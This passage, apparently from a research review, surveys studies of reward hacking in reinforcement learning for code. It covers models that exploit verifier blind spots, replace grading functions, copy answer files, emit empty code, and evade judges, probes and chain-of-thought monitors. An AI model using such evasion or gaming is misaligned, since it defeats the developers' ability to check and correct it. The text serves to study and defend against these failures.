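Researchers have compared random and systematic errors mostly in verifiers, which decide whether an answer is correct. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer is like a flow checker that misses a flow, since both give full reward to output that should not get it. Rejecting a right answer is like raising a false alarm.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier for decimal arithmetic. An error counts as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and as systematic if it depends on the question or the text of the answer. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. When the verifier made no errors, the models improved from about 20 to 90 per cent of the reward. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the models'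 final performance.

Systematic errors had very different effects. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model started its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent without planted errors.

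The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also compared a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the true value with one that accepted them within the same margin on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results. They suggest that it systematically pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

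Two other quantities predicted the outcome better: how often the model produced the trigger before training, and whether answers with the trigger tended to be right, measured by the average advantage a perfect verifier would give them. Common triggers caused collapse when they went with wrong answers and usually stopped progress early when they went with right ones. Rare triggers that went with wrong answers tended to fade.

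That last result suggests the three-behaviour calculation may be too pessimistic about rare routes. The triggers in this comparison started in 5 to 15 per cent of outputs, so even the rare ones were more common than the 1 per cent assumed for unflagged copying. They probably faded because the model learned the arithmetic quickly, so honest answers soon earned almost the full reward. On harder tasks, honest answers would take longer to earn that much.

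False alarms can be systematic as well, and a model can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. A coding model might likewise stop using a harmless construct that the checker keeps flagging. In the calculation, this would restore the honest payoff from 1.25 to 1.55 and reduce the odds at β = 0.5 from 1.0 to 0.55. The drawback would be code written in an odd style to suit the checker.

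Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. In one study they cover, incomplete programming tests accepted wrong programs and inflated the training reward, but those programs did not become more common over 800 steps and accuracy on held-out tests was unaffected. Random errors can still lower final accuracy when there is a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, and one Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped 30 per cent of the rewards, although J was still 0.4.

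The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. No theory yet covers exploitable errors under the group-based training that most of these studies use.

A blind spot also matters less if it is unreliable. Gupta and Joshi report that a trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. In the calculation, a copying route that the checker flags half the time earns 2.0, which is still more than honest work, but the odds at β = 0.5 fall from 1.0 to 0.05. The route earns less than honest work if the checker flags it more than 75 per cent of the time, or more than 42.5 per cent if the penalty is 6.

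A developer could use this by running a second, slower checker on a random sample of submissions. It would need different blind spots from the first, and any false alarms it added would raise these thresholds. The larger penalty helps here because the route now has some chance of incurring it.

### Finding a blind spot

Training can reinforce a behaviour only after the model has produced it. Each of Wong and colleagues' runs contains 102,400 rollouts. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of using some unflagged route in each rollout, the route has roughly a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in a run. The KL formula does not account for this limit because it describes the best policy over all possible outputs, including those never sampled in training.

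In 100,000 rollouts, a route past the checker with a one-in-10,000 chance per rollout would appear about ten times, while a one-in-a-million route would probably not appear at all. In a run with a thousand times as many rollouts, the one-in-a-million route would appear about a hundred times. A checker that held up in a small experiment may therefore fail in a larger run, even if the checker and the tasks stay the same.

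Even one appearance can produce a strong update. The usual method divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and Wong and colleagues sample 16 attempts per problem. If fifteen honest attempts fail and one unflagged copy passes, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If half the group had passed, its advantage would be 1. The update therefore reinforces code that exploits a blind spot most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve.

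Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in a language model that acted as a judge. The trained models exploited six of them, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478, so some of the six would have looked safe in a shorter run.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the three behaviours as independent, but the same parameters produce all three. A penalty on flagged copying could teach the model to avoid the answer file, which would reduce unflagged copying too. It could also teach a general habit of concealment, which would make unflagged routes more likely than expected from their starting share. Wong and colleagues found some evidence of the second effect, since evasion learned against one judge also reduced the accuracy of judges not used in training.

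The calculation also fixes the honest success rate at 35 per cent, which training is meant to raise. At 70 per cent, the payoff gap shrinks from 2.25 to 1.2, and the odds of copying at β = 0.5 fall from 1.0 to about 0.12. Applying the KL formula to single outputs would lower the odds further, to about 0.035, because it favours honest attempts that succeed without a false alarm, and these earn 3.5, the same as an unflagged copy. A real model should fall between these cases, depending on how much it can learn to solve. On tasks it cannot learn to solve, copying keeps its full advantage.

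As with laundering in general, the model doesn't have to intend evasion for this to happen, because the odds depend only on starting probabilities, payoffs and β. A model that can reason about how developers check its work might try unflagged routes more often. That would raise their starting probabilities, but training would still select among routes in the same way.

### Overoptimisation

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. In reinforcement learning, it appears as reward overoptimisation, where the training reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for overoptimisation in 2023, using learned reward models that give continuous scores. A flow checker is a fixed program with a yes-or-no verdict, so those laws may not apply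 to it, but overoptimisation can still occur.

Le and colleagues saw this pattern with the static analyser that Yao and colleagues built. Half of the reward came from the analyser and half from unit tests. They measured how often the model's programs were both correct and secure on held-out tasks. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the training reward kept rising while this score eventually declined. It ended at 38.75 per cent, compared with 49.27 per cent when the security reward came from running attacks on the programs.

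Averaging the analyser with a learned security score did not help (the result was 38.01), but averaging either of them with the attack-based reward gave a result above 50. A second checker seems to help more when it uses a different kind of evidence.

The decline could have causes other than the model learning to hide flows from the analyser. The held-out score counts a secure program as a failure if it doesn't work, so broken code could explain part of the decline. Some programs may also contain weaknesses that the analyser wasn't designed to find.

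## Experiments that reward code for passing a flow analysis

Researchers have included flow analysers in the reward for code-writing models, mostly to make them write more secure code. In these experiments, the source is untrusted input, such as text from a web form, and the sink is a sensitive operation, such as a database call. The results are relevant to stolen test answers because in both cases the model can learn either to remove the forbidden flow or to hide it from the analyser.

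### A flow detector and unit tests in one reward

The experiment by Yao and colleagues is known as REAL. Before their detector searches for unsanitised flows, it converts each program to static single assignment form, in which every variable gets its value exactly once, so each use of a value leads back to a single assignment. In a simple database example, it should flag the first call and pass the second:

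```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < " + limit)
db.execute("SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price < ?", (limit,))
```

The first call pastes the user's text into the command, while the second sends it separately as a parameter, which the database treats only as a value.

The detector covers 18 kinds of weakness. Its verdict and the unit tests each made up half of the reward, and a program that would not run got −1 instead. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. One of their datasets, SafeSQL, contains database tasks that invite SQL injection. These are the results for the largest model on 85 held-out tasks:

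| Reward during training | Passes unit tests | Passes the detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Unit tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on unit tests alone reduced the number of the model's programs that passed the security detector from 75 to 5. The smaller models' pass rates also fell, from 54 to 5 per cent and from 46 to 8 per cent. This can happen because a program passes a unit test if its query returns the right rows, however it builds the query. Adding the detector to the reward reversed the decline and lowered the unit-test score by only one task in 85.

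The second security dataset, SecCodePLT+, is harder and covers more kinds of weakness. With the combined reward, the 7B model's pass rate on the detector rose from 39.0 to 82.9 per cent on this dataset. The share of programs that passed both checks rose from 11.0 to 61.6 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent with either reward alone.

At least some of this improvement was real. Yao and colleagues show how the smallest model's answer to one SafeSQL task changed during training. At first the model pasted user input into the query and got the query's logic wrong. Later it sent the input as parameters, but the logic was still wrong. By the end it had corrected the logic and converted the user's price limit to a number before using it. Sending input as parameters removes the injection flaw, so in this example the model did not hide the flow.

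The same detector supplied both the training reward and the final security score. If the model had learned to hide some flows from it, the detector would have classed those programs as secure both in training and in the final evaluation. A pass rate of 100 per cent therefore shows only that the detector found no insecure flows.

The same problem affects a comparison in which Yao and colleagues replaced the detector's reward with one from safety tests, which run a program on inputs chosen to expose a flaw. On SecCodePLT+, code from the 7B model trained on the safety tests passed the detector 47.0 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for the model trained on the detector. That gap isn't surprising, since only the second model was trained on the measure used to score both. The detector-trained model also passed more unit tests (75.6 against 63.4 per cent), which the choice of security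 measure can't explain.

Some of the rise to 82.9 per cent on the detector may also come from avoiding false alarms. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned other models to imitate safe reference solutions. These models passed 87 to 89 per cent of the unit tests on SecCodePLT+, but only about 51 per cent of their programs passed the detector, at all three model sizes. Perhaps they copied the solutions' behaviour better than their security. But the detector may also wrongly flag many of the reference solutions, in which case part of the rise came from learning a style that the detector accepts. Running the detector on the reference solutions would help settle this.

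### Programs that pass because they do nothing

An empty program has no flow from any source to any sink, so even a sound checker will pass it. In early experiments on another dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded only security, and the model learned to produce empty code or comments. This isn't laundering, because no forbidden information reaches a sink, but it is often the easiest way to satisfy a flow checker. A developer who tracks only how often the checker flags code would mistake it for success.

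Unit tests, where they exist, prevent a model from earning the reward by writing no code. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) rewarded some tasks for security alone, using Amazon's CodeGuru analyser, and their models learned that "generating no code is always 'secure.'" The researchers then gave the full reward only to responses that contained code and passed the analyser. A refusal without code still earned a reward of 0.8, because the model was supposed to refuse malicious requests.

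With these numbers, a model whose code is flagged on more than one in five attempts at a task gets more reward by refusing. False alarms count toward that fraction, so a developer who uses this kind of partial reward needs to know how often the analyser flags good code.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, had no unit tests for most of their tasks, so their system, SecCoderX, compares each program with the one the model wrote before training. It gives a bonus if the new program's length is between 30 per cent shorter and 50 per cent longer, and deducts points otherwise. A second term rewards similar code structure.

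The length term is there partly because empty code would otherwise always count as safe. But removing it lowered the share of secure programs by 5.7 percentage points and left the functionality score almost unchanged. Removing the structure term lowered the functionality score by 5.6 points, so that term seems to have done more to keep the programs working. Both terms also discourage good fixes that require rewriting most of the program.

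Broken code can pass a static analyser too. *SecureCodeRL* used Bandit, a tool that mostly matches risky patterns in Python code, for 40 per cent of the reward. On 20 test prompts per model, Bandit flagged none of the outputs before or after reinforcement learning. But only 15 to 60 per cent of the outputs were valid Python, depending on the model, and Bandit can't analyse a program it can't parse.

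The security term was the same for all of these outputs, so it could not favour any of them. A rougher count of risky patterns did rise in one of the trained models, and *SecureCodeRL* attributes the rise to longer and more varied programs. With 20 prompts and no Bandit flags, the experiment provides very little evidence on whether a Bandit penalty teaches a model to hide anything.

### Scoring the same reward with hidden tests

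Le and colleagues retrained models with the reward from REAL and scored them with tests that the reward did not use. They kept the SecCodePLT+ tasks and the unit-test half of the reward, and changed only the security half between configurations. The benchmark has its own unit tests and safety tests for 164 held-out tasks, and a program had to pass both to count.

The experiments trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on each of six rewards, using three random seeds for each configuration. Each run made 50 passes through 655 tasks, with eight attempts per task on each pass, or about 260,000 rollouts.

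Their own reward, FALCON, comes from running the program. Before training, a language model read the untrained model's solutions and wrote a fixed set of attack scripts for each task. Each script calls the program with hostile input, and rules inspect the run. For SQL injection, the rule checks whether the hostile text appeared inside the query instead of in a separate parameter. For leaked secrets, the script plants a secret with a recognisable marker, and the rule searches the program's output for the marker.

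Both rules test for a flow from a source to a sink, so the experiment compares a static flow analysis with flow checks on actual runs. The second rule depends on recognising the marker, so it would presumably miss a secret the program had re-encoded. A two-run test could detect that flow, but it would require another run.

The learned score in the table comes from SecCodePRM, a model trained to rate the security of code. Each combined reward is the average of its two parts.

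| Security half of the reward | 3B, correct and secure | 7B, correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Static detector from REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| Learned score | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| Attack scripts (FALCON) | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| Static detector and learned score | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| Static detector and attack scripts | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| Learned score and attack scripts | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Le and colleagues do not label the figures in the last two rows, so matching them to the two pairs relies on the order in which the rewards are listed.

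Training with the static detector's reward produced a score 10.5 points lower than training with the attack-based reward at 3B, and 11.6 points lower at 7B. With 164 tasks, the standard error of a single score is about 4 points, and extra seeds don't remove the part that comes from the choice of tasks. The difference between the two rewards is probably real because it appears at both sizes, but a difference of 2 points, such as the one between 68.70 and 70.87, could easily be noise.

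The 3B model, the smaller of the two, showed the clearest overoptimisation when trained on the static detector's reward, and its held-out score eventually fell. The experiment therefore does not suggest that larger models overoptimise more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The combined rewards also show that the static detector still supplied useful information. At 3B, adding it to the attack scripts raised the score from 49.27 to 57.25. The detector probably helps as long as another signal reduces the reward for programs that exploit its gaps.

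The type of error a checker makes may also matter. REAL's detector allows false alarms in order to miss fewer flaws, while FALCON's training reward avoids false alarms and gives full security credit even to a program that no script could test. The rewards differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to false alarms alone, but the result fits the earlier calculation in which false alarms made honest work less rewarding.

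### Other explanations for the gap

The two studies give different figures for models trained with the REAL reward, especially at 3B. Yao and colleagues, using their own detector, found that 60.4 per cent of their 3B model's programs on SecCodePLT+ were both correct and secure. Le and colleagues, using hidden tests, found 38.75 per cent for theirs. At 7B the figures were 61.6 and 57.1 per cent. Laundering would produce a gap of this kind, because a laundered flow passes the detector but fails a test that exposes it. However, the two studies trained their models with different algorithms, and there are several other possible explanations.

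Le and colleagues describe the decline at 3B only as a drop in the combined score, so broken code could account for part of it. Separate curves for the unit tests and the safety tests would show which of the two fell.

Two security measures can also disagree without any laundering, because each covers flaws that the other doesn't. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, the 3B model trained on safety tests did badly on the detector, and only 24.4 per cent of its programs passed both the unit tests and the detector. A model trained on either measure may therefore look worse on the other. Laundering would increase the share of flaws that the detector misses, and measuring that increase requires an independent check before and after training.

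The attack-based reward also had an advantage over the static one because the attack scripts, like the hidden safety tests, judge a program by running it, so a model trained on the scripts is likely to do well on the tests. Le and colleagues compared FALCON, which they developed, with other people's rewards. They used the same training settings for every reward, which makes the comparison fairer, but settings that suit one reward may not suit another. Models trained with FALCON also stayed closer to the starting model, as measured by KL, so some of the difference may come from the other models drifting further.

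Le and colleagues warn that static analysis can reward superficial rewrites that remove a warning but leave the flaw in place. Such rewrites would be laundering, but their paper gives no example of a trained model writing one. The widening gap is consistent with laundering but doesn't establish it. A two-run test on detector-approved programs that the model wrote before and after training would give stronger evidence.

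### Feedback without training

A model can also respond to an analyser's reports without changes to its weights. Le and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to solve the 119 tasks of CWEval, a benchmark that tests functionality and security. They then gave it four rounds of feedback from one of four sources. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the programs improved by the source's own measure and by hidden tests.

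| Source of feedback | Gain by its own measure | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scripts with rules and a model judging the runs (FALCON) | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Language model judging the source code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Model-written tests with expected outputs | 11.8 | −1.7 |

CodeQL is a widely used static analyser that can trace data through several functions, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a flow checker. The gain on CodeQL carried over fully to the hidden tests, which is evidence against the idea that models generally hide flows from a static analyser once they get feedback from it. The gain on the hidden tests could exceed the gain on CodeQL because those tests also reward repairs to functionality.

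However, the gain of 6.7 points is small, at eight tasks out of 119. The repair loop also applies less pressure than training, because nothing the model does on one task is reinforced on the next. But four revisions were enough to produce a large gap with the language-model judge, so the short loop can't fully explain why there was no gap with CodeQL.

CodeQL may have had little effect because it found so few of the flaws. On CWEval, Le and colleagues measured a true-positive rate of 33.58 per cent and a false-positive rate of 17.95 per cent. Each of their labels applies to a single test input, while CodeQL classifies the whole program, which may put it at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues also found CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on SecCodePLT+, which is partly why they wrote their own detector.

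If a checker for stolen answers had these error rates and made its errors at random, the penalty would have to be about 12.5, by the earlier calculation, for honest work to score higher than copying. An honest attempt would then lose about 2.2 points on average to false alarms. Giving up scores higher than trying when that loss exceeds 1.05, so the model would earn the most by submitting a program that solves nothing. A checker this inaccurate can still help in a repair loop, where a false alarm causes one unnecessary revision, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

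FALCON's fixed rules did much better, with a true-positive rate of 97.38 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2.33 per cent. But these rates apply to runs on the benchmark's own test inputs, and in normal use somebody must first find an input that exposes the flaw. With GPT-5.4 writing the attacks, one script per task produced a violation on about 20 per cent of tasks, and 10 to 20 scripts per task produced one on about 40 per cent. The scripts used during training were fixed in advance, so a model could learn to resist those particular attacks. Le and colleagues suggest writing new ones periodically, which would add to the cost.

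In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found that much less of the improvement carried over. They tested three models with several kinds of feedback from Semgrep and Bandit. In one version, Semgrep checks the program after every line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged code, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue from there.

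The experiments compared four kinds of analyser feedback on each of the three models, using RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks selected because analysers tend to flag their solutions. In all twelve comparisons, feedback significantly increased the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. An independent judge confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only two of the twelve, and in seven it estimated a lower share of such programs than without feedback.

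The independent judge was a language model and made mistakes. Two human experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, and the judge agreed with each expert on just over 70 per cent. An unreliable judge makes real gains harder to confirm, but would not by itself make the estimates fall.

Lunghi and colleagues suggest that optimising against analysers can make flaws less visible without fixing them, and their data support this in some cases. When the system interrupted a model on RiskyPy, 8.6 to 12.1 per cent of the outcomes were working programs that no longer triggered the original alert but were still insecure. These figures are upper limits on how often the original flaw remained undetected, because some of these programs may have had that flaw fixed and still contain another. Lunghi and colleagues note that these outcomes do not necessarily mean the model hid the flaw.

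False alarms and broken programs probably explain much of the rest. Between 39 and 52 per cent of the working programs that the analysers flagged on RiskyPy were already secure. When a model rewrites one of these to remove the alert, the number of programs without alerts rises but the number of secure ones does not. The models also broke programs while responding to alerts. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, line-by-line feedback raised the share of working programs without alerts from 10.0 to 57.1 per cent, but the share that worked at all fell from 96.3 to 82.2 per cent.

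Some of this damage came from alerts about things the task required. Semgrep flagged a network setting that the servers in another benchmark needed in order to receive connections. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. A flow checker that flagged an agent for revising its work after a failed test could do similar harm, which is another reason to declassify test results before the checker affects the model.

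Semgrep and Bandit mainly match patterns in the code, and Lunghi and colleagues note that a more precise data-flow analysis could change their results. These findings are therefore weaker evidence about flow checkers than the CodeQL result is, although they come from many more comparisons.

### Reasons for choosing another reward

Wu and colleagues considered using static analysers for their reward but rejected them for three reasons. First, the analysers cover only a fixed set of weaknesses and languages. Second, tools such as CodeQL are too slow to score thousands of rollouts at each training step. Third, many analysers need a program that compiles, while coding tasks often ask for a single function.

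Batching programs partly solves the speed problem. Liu and colleagues found that most of the delay came from restarting the analyser for each program. They packed many programs into one request, as if they were files in the same project, and could then check thousands in less than a minute. The compilation problem is most serious for languages such as C and C++. It matters less for Python, where Yao and colleagues' detector could analyse short programs directly.

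Limited coverage is harder to fix, and replacing the analyser with a language model doesn't necessarily help. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect flaws. Averaged over four benchmarks, it found 81.2 per cent of the vulnerable programs, but about four in ten of its alarms were false. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, the learned score did worse than the static detector at both model sizes. This doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues' result, because the learned models were different.

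The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards for ordinary code generation on running the program whenever tests are available. Le and colleagues' results suggest doing the same for security and adding static analysis. However, running attacks on every rollout takes more compute, and a secure verdict means only that none of those attacks succeeded.

### Injection flaws and answer files

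All of these experiments trained or guided models to avoid security weaknesses, but a grader's answer file creates different incentives. Injection flaws are usually easy to fix. A program that sends user input as a parameter still returns the right rows and keeps its functional reward. On SafeSQL, adding the detector to the reward lowered the 7B model's unit-test score by about one percentage point. Removing the forbidden flow was therefore easy and well rewarded, so there is little reason to expect models to hide it instead.

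When code uses stolen answers, removing the flow can lose the model the whole reward for passing, because honest code will fail if the model can't solve the task. Even if a flow checker works well against SQL injection, training may therefore push the model much harder to evade it when it guards an answer file, especially on hard tasks.

The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters in the REAL and FALCON training runs, and they wrote short programs in one attempt. A coding agent works over many steps and can move data through files and separate processes, where a detector built for short programs can fail to trace it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tests how well detectors recognise cheating in records of longer work, which average 26 turns, but it does not train a model against the detectors. Wong and colleagues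 and Jiang and colleagues penalised models for cheating during training, but they used detectors other than flow checkers.

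## Experiments that penalise other detectors of cheating

REAL and FALCON reveal little about what happens when a model must give up reward to satisfy a checker. Experiments on cheating put models in that position. Some use a judge instead of a flow checker. A judge is a language model that reads a response and scores it for cheating. Others use a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). These experiments are indirect evidence about flow checkers, but they have better controls. In most of them, the researchers had a separate way of knowing which responses cheated, so they could distinguish a model that had stopped cheating from one that still cheated but was no longer caught.

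### Penalties and visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested a penalty on this reasoning in their 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a monitor read the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning and penalised any that revealed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Wong and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such a penalty can leave the cheating in place and make the reasoning less revealing, which researchers call obfuscation.

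Baker and colleagues proposed penalising only a model's outputs, so that its reasoning would stay useful to a monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that this can fail too. One of its tasks resembles the case of the stolen answer file. Qwen3-8B worked in a terminal and submitted its answer by calling a Python script. The right answer was random, so the only reliable way to find it was to read it in the script. The researchers penalised outputs that mentioned the script or reading it, but did not penalise the reasoning. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often.

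The paper identifies two causes. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to make all its text look safe. Later text also depends on earlier text, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to come before innocent-looking outputs, the reward reinforces both. The researchers addressed the first cause by using separate models for the reasoning and the output, and the second by removing the part of the update that rewards reasoning for how the output looks. Together these changes solved the problem in the terminal task. In a question-answering task with the answer in a hint, they reduced the training reward to almost zero.

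In a third task, the model had to factor a polynomial's derivative, and the penalised text disappeared from its reasoning too. In the discussion of *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, an online summary of the work, the researchers agree that this was not obfuscation, because the model had stopped writing the text they penalised.

A flow penalty on submitted code is also a penalty on outputs, but a model can't avoid it by leaving something out of its reasoning. The terminal experiment penalised talk about reading the script, while a flow checker would penalise submitting what the script contained. The pressure on the reasoning should therefore be weaker, though perhaps not zero, since reasoning that openly plans to copy the file may lead more often to code that the checker flags.

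Concealment can also carry over to new tasks. In informal experiments with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, penalising the models for revealing cheating on some multiple-choice tasks led them to cheat without revealing it on tasks outside the training set. The clearest results are a selection from four runs, and the models did not need to reason to cheat. The results therefore show that such transfer is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

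### A coding task with a replaceable grader

In the most detailed experiment on cheating in code, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems, with its chain of thought switched off. Each problem included the name of the function that would run the tests, and a submission could replace that function with its own version, so the model could earn the full reward without solving the problem. Nobody prompted or fine-tuned the model to cheat, but without a detector it learned to do so in all ten runs.

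Each set-up had ten runs with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training problems. A run counted as cheating once cheats outnumbered correct solutions or the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting level. The second condition covers models that satisfied the detector by giving up on the problems.

The probe was trained on general examples of deception, not on cheating in this task. It caught 51 per cent of the cheating programs in the task and wrongly flagged 9.6 per cent of the others. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, which was told how the grading worked but not about the loophole. It caught 67 per cent of cheats, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent. With either detector and the standard penalty of 3.0, most runs still ended in cheating. The models trained against the judge solved slightly more test problems than the starting model,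 and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

Low accuracy doesn't fully explain this failure. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy did as well as or better than real ones whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Youden's J, the share of cheats flagged minus the share of honest solutions flagged, was 0.40 for the 70 per cent detector and 0.64 for the judge. The judge should therefore have made cheating much less rewarding than that detector did, but it was no more effective. This is probably because the model could learn which cheats the judge missed but couldn't predict the simulated detector's random errors.

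### Judges that lost accuracy during training

The same experiment included three other judges. The table gives their performance before training and the accuracy each lost on the responses from three runs that used Qwen3 235B in the reward.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Cheats caught | False alarms | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in the reward) | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 43% |
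| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 30% |

The other three judges were not used in those runs, but they lost about three-quarters as much accuracy as the judge that was. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval for DeepSeek of 19 to 50 per cent, but all three intervals exclude zero. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been too weak or poorly prompted. Whatever the cause, a developer who used one of these judges as a held-out check would have badly underestimated the amount of cheating.

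Performance before training was also a poor guide to which judge to use. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same scores, but models trained with GLM as the detector solved 19.4 per cent of test problems, while those trained with Qwen as the detector solved 12.7 per cent. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy, though four judges are too few to establish a rule. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

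To learn how the model evaded the judge, Wong and colleagues had a language model list features of the responses, then tested which ones correlated with the judge's verdicts on cheats. They found significant correlations in 37 of 70 tests, compared with the three or four expected by chance, though each correlation was small. Some of the features correlated with missed cheats changed how a response presented the code but not whether it cheated, and several became more common during training.

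### Stronger and weaker use of a detector

A detector has to affect the reward enough to make cheating unattractive. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and the threshold for flagging. They also compared screening against a fixed penalty and a penalty proportional to the detector's score. They then measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps.

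Runs with a larger share cheated less often (a correlation of −0.65). With small or infrequent penalties, the model learned to cheat without first learning to evade the detector, because cheating still increased its reward. With larger penalties, evasion of the probe became more common, though this relationship was weaker (a correlation of magnitude 0.24). The strongest setting combined a proportional penalty with twice the usual weight, and in 40 per cent of those runs the model wrote the unflagged non-answers described earlier.

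Screening stopped the model from changing its activations to evade the probe, but not from using cheats that the probe already missed. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every cheat, four of ten runs still learned to cheat. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it replaced the grading function and failed the real tests. Submissions that replaced the function but solved the problem therefore stayed in training and earned the full reward. This reinforced the habit of replacing the function, including on problems the model could not solve. With only ten runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

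The same thing could happen with an answer file. If a program opens the file but submits its own correct solution, no forbidden information flows from the file to the submission, so a flow checker should pass it. Training could then reinforce opening the file, and a program that already opens it needs only a small change to copy the answer. If the task never requires opening the file, the developer could avoid this by flagging any attempt to do so.

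### Design changes that helped

Easier problems reduced cheating with and without a detector. Wong and colleagues compared three training sets of equal size, on which the starting model scored 20, 38 and 49 per cent. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set and in 60 per cent of runs on the easiest, where cheating began about 70 steps later. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed that rate, so the later start doesn't explain why fewer runs led to cheating. A model that can solve more problems has less to gain from cheating, as in the earlier calculation.

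Probes worked better when they were trained on cheats from the task itself. One probe, trained on programs from three earlier runs in which the model had cheated, suppressed cheating when the researchers repeated those runs and in seven new ones, although the model still learned to evade it in the new runs. Collecting examples from a run and then repeating it is probably too expensive for production training.

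Wong and colleagues then combined several changes and tested them on two other tasks. They lowered the thresholds for a flag, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, switched to a more capable judge, and used the probe for screening instead of penalties. In one task, the model answered medical questions and received half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it wrote short biographies under a reward that overvalued detail, and it learned to invent facts.

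On the medical task, these changes reduced cheating to the rate seen in models trained without the loophole. Cheating fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. On the biographies, cheating fell by 86.2 points with the improved judge but only about 9 with the improved probe. Screening and easier problems made the probe slightly less effective on this task.

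The share of correct facts in the biographies was 23 per cent before training, 11 per cent after training without a detector and 32 per cent after training with the improved judge. Models trained on a reward that did not overvalue detail reached 49 per cent. The improved judge therefore stopped most of the invention but did not raise accuracy as much as a better reward did. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped cheating without some loss of performance. They tested only one small model, on tasks with known loopholes, and a larger model might find more complicated ways to cheat.

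### Whether penalties change internal representations

A model can evade a probe by writing cheats that the probe already misses, or by changing its activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues measure the second effect, which they call representation drift, by scoring the same text with both the original and the trained model's activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score from the trained model's activations was 0.24 lower on average. With that drop, a cheat that would have scored 0.60 would score 0.36, below the threshold of 0.48.

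There is a theoretical reason to doubt that an ordinary penalty would cause drift. Let π(y) be the probability of a response y, and let r(y) be its reward, which depends on the model's activations because the probe reads them. A small change in the model's parameters changes the expected reward by

Σ ∇π(y)·r(y) + Σ π(y)·∇r(y).

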